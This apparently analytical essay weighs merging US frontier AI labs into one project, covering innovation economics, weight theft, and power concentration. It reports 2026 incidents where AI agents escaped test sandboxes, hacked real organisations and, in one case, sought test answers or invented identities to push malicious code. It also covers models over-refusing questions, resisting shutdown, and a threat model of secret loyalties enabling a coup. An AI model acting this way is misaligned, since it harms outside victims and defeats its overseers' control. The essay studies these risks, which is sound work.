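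Arrow counted a firm as a monopolist only if nobody else could enter its market. He treated a temporary lead, which newcomers could overturn with their own inventions, as closer to competition. A single project with a legal ban on rivals would be a monopoly in his sense, but a privately merged lab might not be if new companies could still raise money and train frontier models.

Some evidence supports the replacement effect. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021), a review of the research, describes a study of hard-disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established makers had lower costs and a motive to keep newcomers out, but they innovated less than the newcomers because new drives would have taken sales from their old ones.

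### Why a dominant firm might invent more

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with market power drive much technical progress. Their profits pay for research, and they keep more of the returns because fewer rivals can copy the result.

The funding argument is weak for American AI labs, which have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors while competing hard. The copying argument is stronger. Suppose a discovery costs 60 and is worth 100 to the industry. If five labs can all use it immediately and each gains 20, none of them will pay for it alone, but a merged lab would. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, agrees that competition can reduce research when inventors cannot exclude imitators. AI labs can only partly exclude them, since open-weight developers have often matched frontier models within about six months. But Gilbert also surveyed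 the evidence and found little sign that monopoly promotes new products, and some sign that competition does.

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist may also invent to keep a newcomer out. Suppose a monopolist would earn 120 with a new technology. If a newcomer gets it first, the newcomer earns 50 and the monopolist's profit falls to 40. Getting the technology first is then worth 80 to the monopolist but only 50 to the newcomer, so the monopolist will outspend the newcomer to get it. The monopolist has more to gain because two competing firms earn less between them than one firm would alone.

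Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, argued that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on firms being unable to sell a patent after winning it. If firms can trade patents, the one that can develop the technology more efficiently wins the race. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* notes that the original proof also assumes that invention is certain. AI research is uncertain, and a monopolist has less reason to hurry because it keeps profiting from its existing product until a breakthrough comes.

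A monopolist also loses its motive to innovate if nobody can threaten it. In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro found that a dominant firm has more incentive to invest than any outsider as long as outsiders can freely enter the patent race. A merged American lab would therefore still have a strong reason to invent if start-ups, open-weight developers or Chinese labs could take its customers, but much less reason if the government kept them all out.

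Arrow's example concerns a cheaper way to make an existing product, while AI labs mostly sell new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares the incentive to develop a new product for a monopolist, which would sell it alongside its old one, and for a newcomer, which would compete against the old one. In its model, the monopolist has the greater incentive if the new product is higher quality than the old one. That condition fits frontier labs, which often keep selling older, cheaper models after they release better ones.

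### Innovation may peak at a middle level of competition

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile the two traditions. Their model has two firms in each industry, which are either level in technology or one step apart. The effect of tougher price competition depends on where a firm stands, as hypothetical profits show:

- Two level firms each earn 40, and a firm that pulls ahead earns 100, so pulling ahead is worth 60. Tougher competition cuts a level firm's profit to 10 and a leader's to 90, so pulling ahead is now worth 80.
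- A firm that is behind earns nothing. Catching up was worth 40 to it before competition became tougher, and is worth only 10 afterwards.

Competition therefore encourages firms that are level with their rivals to invent and discourages those that have fallen behind. It also changes how many industries have level firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, level firms soon separate and the follower has little reason to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is shaped like an upside-down U.

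Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it, and competition by profits as a share of sales, with lower profits meaning more competition. Innovation peaked where profits were about 5% of sales, close to the level in the median industry. The curve kept its shape when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation on competition.

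Later tests of the curve gave mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen list supporting results from France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and South Africa. Other researchers found that innovation fell as competition increased throughout the American data, but rose throughout the Spanish data. According to another re-examination, the original curve resulted from a break in the data around 1982, when the United States set up a new patent appeals court. Griffith and Van Reenen think that the curve has held up reasonably well, but that more competition has usually meant more innovation. Griffith helped write the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge of it.

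The leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another. In this model, firms that are nearly level respond to rivalry by inventing more, so merging the labs would remove a stimulus to innovation. But the model varies only how hard two firms compete, so it cannot be used to estimate how much innovation would be lost in going from several labs to one.

### Several attempts at a hard problem

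One lab might also discover less than five labs with the same total budget, because it might try fewer methods. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), RAND economist Richard Nelson favoured parallel attempts when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which method is best, and early prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 78%. Each has a 60% chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The second adds 24 percentage points, the third 14 and the fifth 5.

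In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells a 1961 example about fighter aircraft in which Nelson used the same 40%. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design that needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build one prototype, or build several and finish the best.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Average time |
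|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

The second prototype saves more money than it costs because it often keeps the air force from finishing a bad design. In the last row, which Scherer added, the air force builds another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. This strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest. Competing AI labs cannot easily follow it, because a rival may finish while they wait. A single project could, and people who want slower progress might prefer this strategy.

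The benefit of parallel attempts depends on their being different. Suppose three labs might all have chosen the same method, in which case they succeed or fail together:

| Chance that all three use the same method | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 40% |

American labs have much in common. They all build language models on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, and train them partly on the same public text. Staff take ideas with them when they change employers. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in late 2024, and several rivals had similar models within about six months.

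The labs differ more in details that they keep secret, such as how they choose training data and design problems for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot say where the labs fall in the table. They also use different chips and take different approaches to safety. They copy each other's successes quickly, which suggests that rivalry mainly provides several chances of making a discovery first and does not keep five distinct research programmes going for long.

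### Rival teams inside one lab

A single lab could fund several teams and give each a different method. Similarly, in 1934 DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and developed five further. The Manhattan Project also pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. In AI, small training experiments cost far less than a full-scale run, so a merged lab could run many of them and pay for only one very large model.

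One advantage of a merged lab over separate companies is that its teams could tell one another about failed experiments instead of repeating them. Arrow thought researchers should start with a wide variety of studies and drop the weaker ones as they learned more, using everyone's results at each step. He recognised that this requires sharing information freely, which competing firms do not do.

Merging the labs would leave one organization to decide which ideas deserve money. If its director wrongly thinks a method is hopeless, every team may have to abandon it. Today a researcher can take a rejected idea to another lab or to investors, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The industry also tries several styles of management at once, and staff and money can move to the company that works best, while a merged lab would have only one style.

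In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, describes a related problem in aircraft procurement. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps flew them against one another. Later the Air Force chose designs from drawings. Companies made optimistic estimates, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and competition ended once it had picked a winner. Teams competing for a director's approval inside a single lab could have the same incentive to promise too much.

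An owner may also decide to stop paying for duplicate work. Google kept DeepMind and Google Brain apart for nine years, then combined them within months of ChatGPT's release. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study of a similar tendency in the US Navy, which pays several companies to develop solutions to a technical problem before buying from at most one. The study's simulations suggest that letting more companies reach the prototype stage would improve the inventions and benefit society. The researcher thought the Navy limited the number because it cared more about containing its own costs.

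### Studies of real mergers

Hard-disk drives provide the most useful comparison, because mergers reduced a global industry from about a dozen makers to three in 20 years. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, built a model of the makers' decisions, fitted it to data from 1996 to 2016, and simulated different merger rules. They found that innovation rises with the number of firms and then levels off. In a 2019 presentation of the work, Igami and Uetake gave these results:

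| Fewest firms that mergers may leave | Innovations in the simulation | Change from a three-firm limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45.5 | −7% |
| Two | 47.8 | −2% |
| Three | 48.8 | – |
| Six | 50.5 | +3% |

The 7% figure probably underestimates the effect of a monopoly. Even when the rules allowed one, the simulated industry averaged 5.8 firms over the whole period because mergers took time. The comparison with AI is also loose, because disk drives from different makers were almost identical and engineers mostly improved them in one way, by increasing their storage. AI labs sell more varied products and have more methods to choose from, so losing a lab could reduce innovation more.

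*Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) studied two mergers that cut the number of hard drive makers from five to three. Research spending, patents, new products and cost to users all improved at Seagate after its merger, while the results for Western Digital were mixed. Two companies are a very small sample, and three rivals remained, so the study is better evidence about combining two AI labs than about combining all of them.

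Griffith and Van Reenen report that a study of computer processors estimated Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its competitor AMD, though higher prices would have left customers worse off. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to improve them to persuade owners to buy again. AI labs mostly charge for continuing access, so a monopoly lab would have less of this incentive.

In the drug industry, some large companies buy a smaller company and then end its most promising project. Griffith and Van Reenen write that in these "killer acquisitions" the smaller company's drug threatens the buyer's inferior one, so the buyer may prefer to keep its existing profits rather than pay for the final trials. This motive resembles the replacement effect, and it could lead a merged AI lab to drop a former rival's promising method. The lab could also drop a project because two teams were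 doing the same work, which would save money without losing an idea. The comparison with drug companies is strongest if the merged lab owned the abandoned method and prevented former staff from pursuing it elsewhere.

The prospect of a merger can also encourage invention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Brett Hollenbeck in which an industry that allows mergers has much more innovation in the long run than one that forbids them. One way this can happen, according to Igami and Uetake, is that the chance of selling a company later makes it more attractive to enter an industry and invest in research. The effect would be weak if the government merged every frontier lab and barred new ones, since investors would have no reason to fund a lab in the hope of selling it.

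In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), Frazier argues that concentration guarantees stagnation, citing Western Union's control of the American telegraph. In the 1880s, sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending 20 words cost 25 cents in England. But England did not have a competitive market, because the Post Office had run the British telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870. The example is also about prices, so it is little evidence about invention. Frazier accepts that having many frontier labs may make the worst outcomes more likely.

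Griffith and Van Reenen conclude from studies of single industries that adding firms to a monopoly increases total innovation, but the gains level off at some point. If so, most of the loss from merging American labs would come from the final mergers, which reduce two or three labs to one. In Gan's model of the race, those last mergers also bring nearly all of the safety benefit.

### When less innovation would be a benefit

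Almost all of these studies treat more innovation as better. Supporters of a merger who think AI is advancing too fast would see fewer discoveries about how to make models more capable as a benefit, provided that discoveries about how to test, understand and control them did not slow down as much.

Suppose that at the present pace AI will become dangerous in 20 months, and that by then researchers will have solved eight of the ten problems they must solve to make it safe. If a merger slowed capability research by 30%, AI would become dangerous in about 29 months instead.

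- If safety research slows by 10%, researchers solve all ten problems in time.
- If it slows by 30%, they again solve eight, and the delay has gained nothing.
- If it slows by 50%, they solve fewer than six, and the merger has made things worse.

Safety research may slow less than other research. A better safety method usually protects a lab's existing products instead of replacing them, so Arrow's replacement effect gives a monopolist little reason to avoid it. Arrow also argued that firms spend too little on basic research that mainly helps other researchers, because they cannot charge for most of its value. Some safety research is like this, and a merged lab would keep more of the benefit of its findings because it would run more of the systems that used them.

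Nelson's conditions suggest that a merger that settled on one approach could damage safety research more than capability research, where labs already share a basic method. Alignment needs a large advance, nobody knows which approach will work, and many experiments are cheap compared with training a frontier model. A merger would also end the rivalry that has led some labs to copy one another's safety measures.

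Research on safety and research on performance also overlap. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. None of the merger studies separates the two kinds of research, so they cannot show which a merger would slow more.

A single project could try to slow only capability research by running several independent alignment teams and one capability programme. It would have to accept making fewer capability discoveries than it could, which its leaders would find hard if the government had created the project to stay ahead of China. Frazier suggests that companies pool their alignment research while continuing to compete, which would share findings but leave the pressure for speed in place.

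## Theft, accidents and undetected errors in one lab or several

Supporters and opponents of a merger both say their arrangement would be more reliable, but they are thinking of different failures. Supporters are thinking of theft, since extra labs give thieves more targets if the weights of any one lab are enough. Opponents are thinking of flaws that do harm only if everyone overlooks them, which more labs would have a chance to notice.

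### Two calculations that point in opposite directions

Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a theft at one lab does not change the chance of a theft at another. The chance that three labs all avoid theft is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so the chance of at least one theft is 14.3%. With five labs it is 22.6%. The same arithmetic applies to releasing a dangerous system, if one release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

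Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that a competent review team would miss 30% of the time. If teams from three labs examine the model independently, all three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Labs that run the same security software can fall to the same attack, and teams that use the same tests can miss the same errors, so real labs are not independent. The next table assumes that the three labs either share a weakness and all succeed or fail together, or share none and succeed or fail independently.

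| Chance that the labs share a weakness | At least one theft | All three miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 9.6% | 16.4% |
| 80% | 6.9% | 24.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 30.0% |

Shared methods make three labs more like one lab in both columns, but the effect is much larger in the last column. At 50%, the chance of a theft falls by a third, while the chance of missing the flaw rises sixfold. Opponents of a merger therefore rely more than supporters do on the labs being different.

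A merged lab would also be a more tempting target, because it would hold the best American model and all the labs' trade secrets. If attackers' extra effort doubled its chance of theft to 10%, it would still be safer than three separate labs, but if the chance tripled to 15%, it would be slightly less safe.

Attackers might also work harder to hide a flaw in the only American frontier model, for example by bribing a researcher to plant it. If better concealment raised each review team's miss rate from 30% to 50%, three independent teams would together miss 12.5% of such flaws.

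A merged lab could employ three review teams and get most of the benefit of separate labs checking for errors, provided the teams used different methods and could report bad news safely. However, one employer could overrule all three. Competing labs do not get this benefit automatically either, because they seldom see each other's unreleased models and can usually look for flaws only after a rival releases a model.

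### The least cautious lab decides

Labs can also make a bad decision in good faith. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member judges whether the action would do more good than harm, and each judgement contains some error. The action goes ahead if even one member favours it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member.

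In a hypothetical example, releasing a model would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each lab's estimate of that value has a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lab releases the model if its estimate is above zero.

- One lab makes this mistake 16% of the time.
- With three labs, the chance that at least one does so is 40%.
- With five, it is 58%.

Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this position should give more weight to what the others think. In the example, five labs would be as safe as one if each released the model only when its estimate was above about 0.8. Each lab would have to hold back some models it believed were beneficial, which is hard when a competitor is close behind.

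How much a merger would help depends on how the merged lab makes decisions. If its chief executive relies on one person's judgement, the chance of a mistaken release is still 16%. If it averages five independent estimates, most of the errors cancel out and the chance falls to about 1%. Five separate labs bound by a majority vote would make the mistake about 3% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from combining judgements, which labs can do without merging.

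Foreign labs and open-weight developers could still act alone. If one foreign lab were as capable as the single project, the chance that at least one of them would make a mistaken release would be 29%. The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A single project that needed approval from many agencies might therefore hold back useful systems.

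### Protecting model weights from theft

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would probably also work closely with the government, so it could use the government's best security, as Forethought's note argues.

Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why this advantage might disappear. A merger could provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before the project had finished its defences. If the project grew larger than the separate labs combined, its extra staff and buildings could cancel the benefit of having fewer systems. The government could also supply strong security to several labs or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and they cannot say which effect is larger.

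They do expect a merger to do more against ordinary thieves than against China. Stronger defences would stop less capable groups, but a state with the most resources and a growing motive might still succeed.

The standard scale for these defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attacker each should usually stop:

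| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND assumes that an attacker at level 4 has about 100 people and $10 million, while one at level 5, the highest level, has about 1,000 people and $1 billion. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited level 5 as a standard that a company probably could not reach without help from national security agencies.

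Those agencies could in principle help five labs reach it. Some of the work, such as designing more secure chips and software, needs doing only once, while vetting staff, guarding buildings and isolating networks must be repeated at each lab. If, for example, the shared work cost 10 units and each lab added 2, protecting one lab would cost 12 and protecting five would cost 20, less than twice as much. Money may not be the main limit, though, because few specialists can design and run defences against the most capable states. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, but they say they are not security experts.

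If the labs stay separate, the weakest one deserves the most attention. Suppose that three labs have theft risks of 2%, 5% and 10%, for a combined risk of 16.2%. Eliminating the risk at the safest lab lowers the total to 14.5%, while halving the risk at the weakest lowers it to 11.6%. The weakest lab matters even more if an attacker can choose a target, which is a reason to set one minimum standard for all of them.

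RAND also recommended keeping weights on a small number of closely controlled systems and giving fewer people access to them. Merging the labs would not achieve this by itself. A single project that served customers from dozens of data centres would still have copies in all of them, while five separate labs could each keep their most dangerous model at one site.

Government control would not guarantee secrecy. Secrets have leaked from the National Security Agency, which has far more experience guarding against foreign spies than any AI lab. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large collection of its documents, and a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016.

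If pooling compute produced a dangerous model several months sooner, the merged project would have that much less time to build its defences. A fair comparison would therefore look at how well each arrangement protected its weights when its own models became dangerous, which might happen on different dates.

### The accidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four American labs broke into real companies' systems during security tests. A British government tester had a similar accident with two American models. Rivals, victims and journalists all had some part in bringing these events to light:

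| Accident | Who noticed | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI also noticed unusual activity | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a July review | Anthropic on 30 July |
| A Meta model breaches an outside service | Unclear; a contractor alerted the labs in late July | Meta on 6 August |
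| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | Unclear; the same contractor alerted the labs | The Wall Street Journal in September |
| Agents target people and software online in a British test, July | The tester's security team | The tester |

The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to let the models go online only to install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

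Hugging Face's monitoring tools flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were.

OpenAI wrote that its security team had also discovered the activity, but the team may not have known then what OpenAI's models had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, found that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then learned that its own models were the attackers. By then, at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

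OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks in which OpenAI had missed the warnings.

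Hugging Face was a victim, not a rival frontier lab, so it would have had the same reasons to investigate if the attacker had been a single national project. The number of labs mattered more to what happened next.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own old tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found all three break-ins by the following day. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. In one incident, a model had uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public library hosting it automatically removed it.

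A single project could have done the same search, perhaps faster, since it would have held every lab's records. But it would have had less reason to publish the results. Anthropic's announcement listed the ways its incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's, and a lab with no rivals cannot gain from such a comparison.

Competition did not make every lab open about security incidents, however. Google acknowledged the Gemini breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It said that its safety checks had worked and that it had not needed to announce the breaches, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A spokesperson said Google had told the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A government-run project might also tell only the authorities,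 especially if it classified its test results.

### One contractor's mistake at several labs

Apart from the Hugging Face attack and the British accident, these breaches all came from tests that Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, ran for Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular also ran a separate OpenAI test that led to a breach, which OpenAI reported on 4 August.

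Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude assumed the real companies it found were part of the exercise. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that one test also used a fictional company whose name matched a real website. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's breach came from the same problem as Anthropic's, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

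The Next Web (2026) called this "a single point of failure in how frontier models get tested". A single point of failure is a part that disables the whole system when it breaks. That description fits the Irregular tests, but the article also included the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own internal test.

Having several labs gave little protection here. The earliest breaches date from April, but no lab is known to have reported the open connection before Anthropic's review in late July. Each of the four labs seems to have trusted Irregular to check the connection, so all four depended on a single check. If each lab had instead had an independent 30% chance of overlooking the fault, the chance of all four doing so would have been under 1%.

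Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular alerted the other labs at about the same time. The timing suggests that Anthropic's search revealed the problem to the other labs, though Google may already have known about its own case.

Opponents of a merger can argue that it would extend this kind of dependence from one contractor to almost everything. A mistake in a single project's training method, safety filter or security software could affect every American frontier model at once. Supporters can answer that the separate labs repeated the same mistake, while a single project would have had only one set of tests to correct. Both arguments assume that ownership determines how many things can fail. But a merged lab could hire several testing companies, and regulators could require separate labs to use different ones.

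The Hugging Face attack gives a practical reason to want different suppliers. When the company's investigators tried to use commercial frontier models to analyze the attack records, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Several American suppliers had made the same choice about safety, and the model that Hugging Face could use came from outside that group.

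Some evidence also suggests that models from different labs fail differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran 122 attempts at a simulated hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. That model misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

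The comparison is rough because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which left instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused. But if every customer had depended on one lab's model, they might all have been using the model with the worse record in this test.

AISI, the outside evaluator in this case, also made mistakes. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm only when data left through an anonymity network. In the most serious episode, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow.

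### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The clearest example of rivals reviewing each other's systems came in the summer of 2025, a year before these accidents, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results together in August.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, assist with misuse, resist being shut down or undermine human oversight. It found that two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. Every model from either company except o3 was at least somewhat too ready to agree with users.

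OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

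These checks were partly independent, because each company chose its own tests and had no commercial reason to excuse the other's weaknesses. Anthropic's results are easier to believe because it published a comparison in which a competitor's model did better than its own.

But the two labs had agreed to the exercise, and each needed the other's cooperation to repeat it. They switched off some of the models' usual safeguards, so the results do not show how often ordinary users would have met the same behaviour. Each lab had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. The models were already on sale, so the tests could reveal flaws but not prevent a dangerous release.

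Rivalry also limited the cooperation. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. A merger would remove that obstacle and let the combined staff run both sets of tests on every model before release. But it would also put the people who wrote the tests and the people who built the models under the same management, and no other American frontier lab would be left to repeat the tests.

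Outside evaluators could replace some of that scrutiny. Anthropic planned to let METR see the full records of its July incidents, and AISI wanted METR to review its own. Neither METR nor AISI has to sell a frontier model, so neither helps its own business by criticising one. But an evaluator can examine only what it is given, as OpenAI's seven-day limit on METR and Redwood showed. If there are several labs, an evaluator refused by one can still learn about common methods and faults from the others. If a single project refused, the evaluator would have no comparable American system to study.

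## How a merger would concentrate power

Rival labs and outside evaluators sometimes catch a lab's mistakes, and they matter even more when the people running a lab deliberately misuse it. A merger would leave fewer of them. Concentration of power is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project in their Forethought note. How much weight this concern deserves depends on how well separate labs restrain one another and the government, which a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested.

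### What one organisation would control

A merger would most directly concentrate capability. The leading American labs are usually within months of one another, so if one lab's model became very good at breaking into computers, another lab's model could soon help defend against it. After a merger, no other American organisation would have a comparable model.

A rival lab also has the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Its researchers can recognise suspicious test results, and it may win customers by publicising them. After a merger, journalists would still want to expose wrongdoing but would lack the expertise to recognise it, and the project's own staff would depend on the project for their jobs. Chinese labs might have both the expertise and the motive, but Americans would have reason to distrust their claims.

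Customers would lose their alternatives, so a private monopoly could raise its prices. A lab with rivals has to release good models or lose business, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. If a newspaper or city government criticised it, the project could cut off their access, leaving them with weaker models. Forethought expects future AI to be so useful that people without it would have much less power to shape their own lives.

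Researchers who object to a lab's conduct can now take their skills to a competitor, which gives managers a reason to listen. A single project's managers would lose less when someone left. If the government classified the work, staff who described it to outsiders could also face prosecution.

A single project would probably grow closer to the executive branch than any of five labs would, because the president and senior officials can give more attention to one lab than to each of several. The project would need the government's money and protection, and the government would need the project's models for defence. Each could then have too much to lose by opposing the other.

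One group would also decide how the models behave for everyone. Developers write rules, often called a model spec, for what a model should refuse and how it should treat disputed subjects, then train the model to follow them. People can now compare how ChatGPT and Claude answer the same question about an election, but with one project, a slant in the rules would reach every user. If the project did only basic training, other companies could adjust the models' behaviour, though they might miss a bias the project had hidden.

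Some of these effects depend on who owns the project. A public project could charge low prices because it would not need to make a profit, and a private one might be more independent of the president.

### How a small group could use AI in a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, analyses the most extreme abuse of such a position, a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one. A plotter needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and in a stable democracy most would refuse. AI much more capable than today's could make their cooperation unnecessary.

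One danger is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order or warn the public about it. An AI workforce might do neither if its developers had trained it to put the president's or a chief executive's instructions first. Davidson and his co-authors think leaders might get such systems because they already have the authority to give orders, or because the armed forces rush to adopt them under threat of war.

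AI systems could also have secret loyalties, like a spy inside a government department. A loyalty of this kind could spread in four steps:

1. A lab's chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow orders.
2. The chief executive tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next and behaves normally in tests.
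4. The armed forces buy systems that these models designed, and the chief executive orders them to seize power.

In 2025, making a model deceptive without anyone noticing would have been very hard, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. Both obstacles could shrink once AI did the research.

The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI capable of hacking military systems, designing new weapons in months or planning a takeover in detail. This danger would exist even if the armed forces had not adopted AI.

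The number of labs matters most for exclusive access, because a merger would leave nobody outside the project with a comparable model. Davidson and his co-authors think government centralisation could give a single project a lead of many years.

Separate labs also give some protection against secret loyalties. To find a well-hidden loyalty, auditors may need AI nearly as good as the lab's own, which a rival could supply. The armed forces can also buy from several labs so that one compromised supplier does not control all their systems. But rivals seldom see each other's training data. And because some past coups needed only a few battalions, a lab that supplied a fifth of the military's systems might still be dangerous.

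How a merger would affect the replacement of staff by AI is less clear. Five labs could all automate their research, and competition gives them a reason to do it quickly. A single project under less pressure could keep people in important posts for longer, if its leaders wanted to.

More labs also mean more leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each lab's leader has a 2% chance of planting a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one of five does so is 9.6%, so a single project is more dangerous only if a plot there would be about five times as likely to succeed. This reasoning does not apply to a plot by the president, because there is one president however many labs there are, and each extra lab is another organisation that might resist.

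Forethought's coup report concludes that the risk of a coup is significantly higher with one frontier project but still serious with several. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. The argument relies on imagined scenarios because the systems it concerns do not exist yet, so the risk of a coup is hard to weigh against the danger of a race, which is equally hard to measure.

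### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under special terms for government customers, and that September it insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

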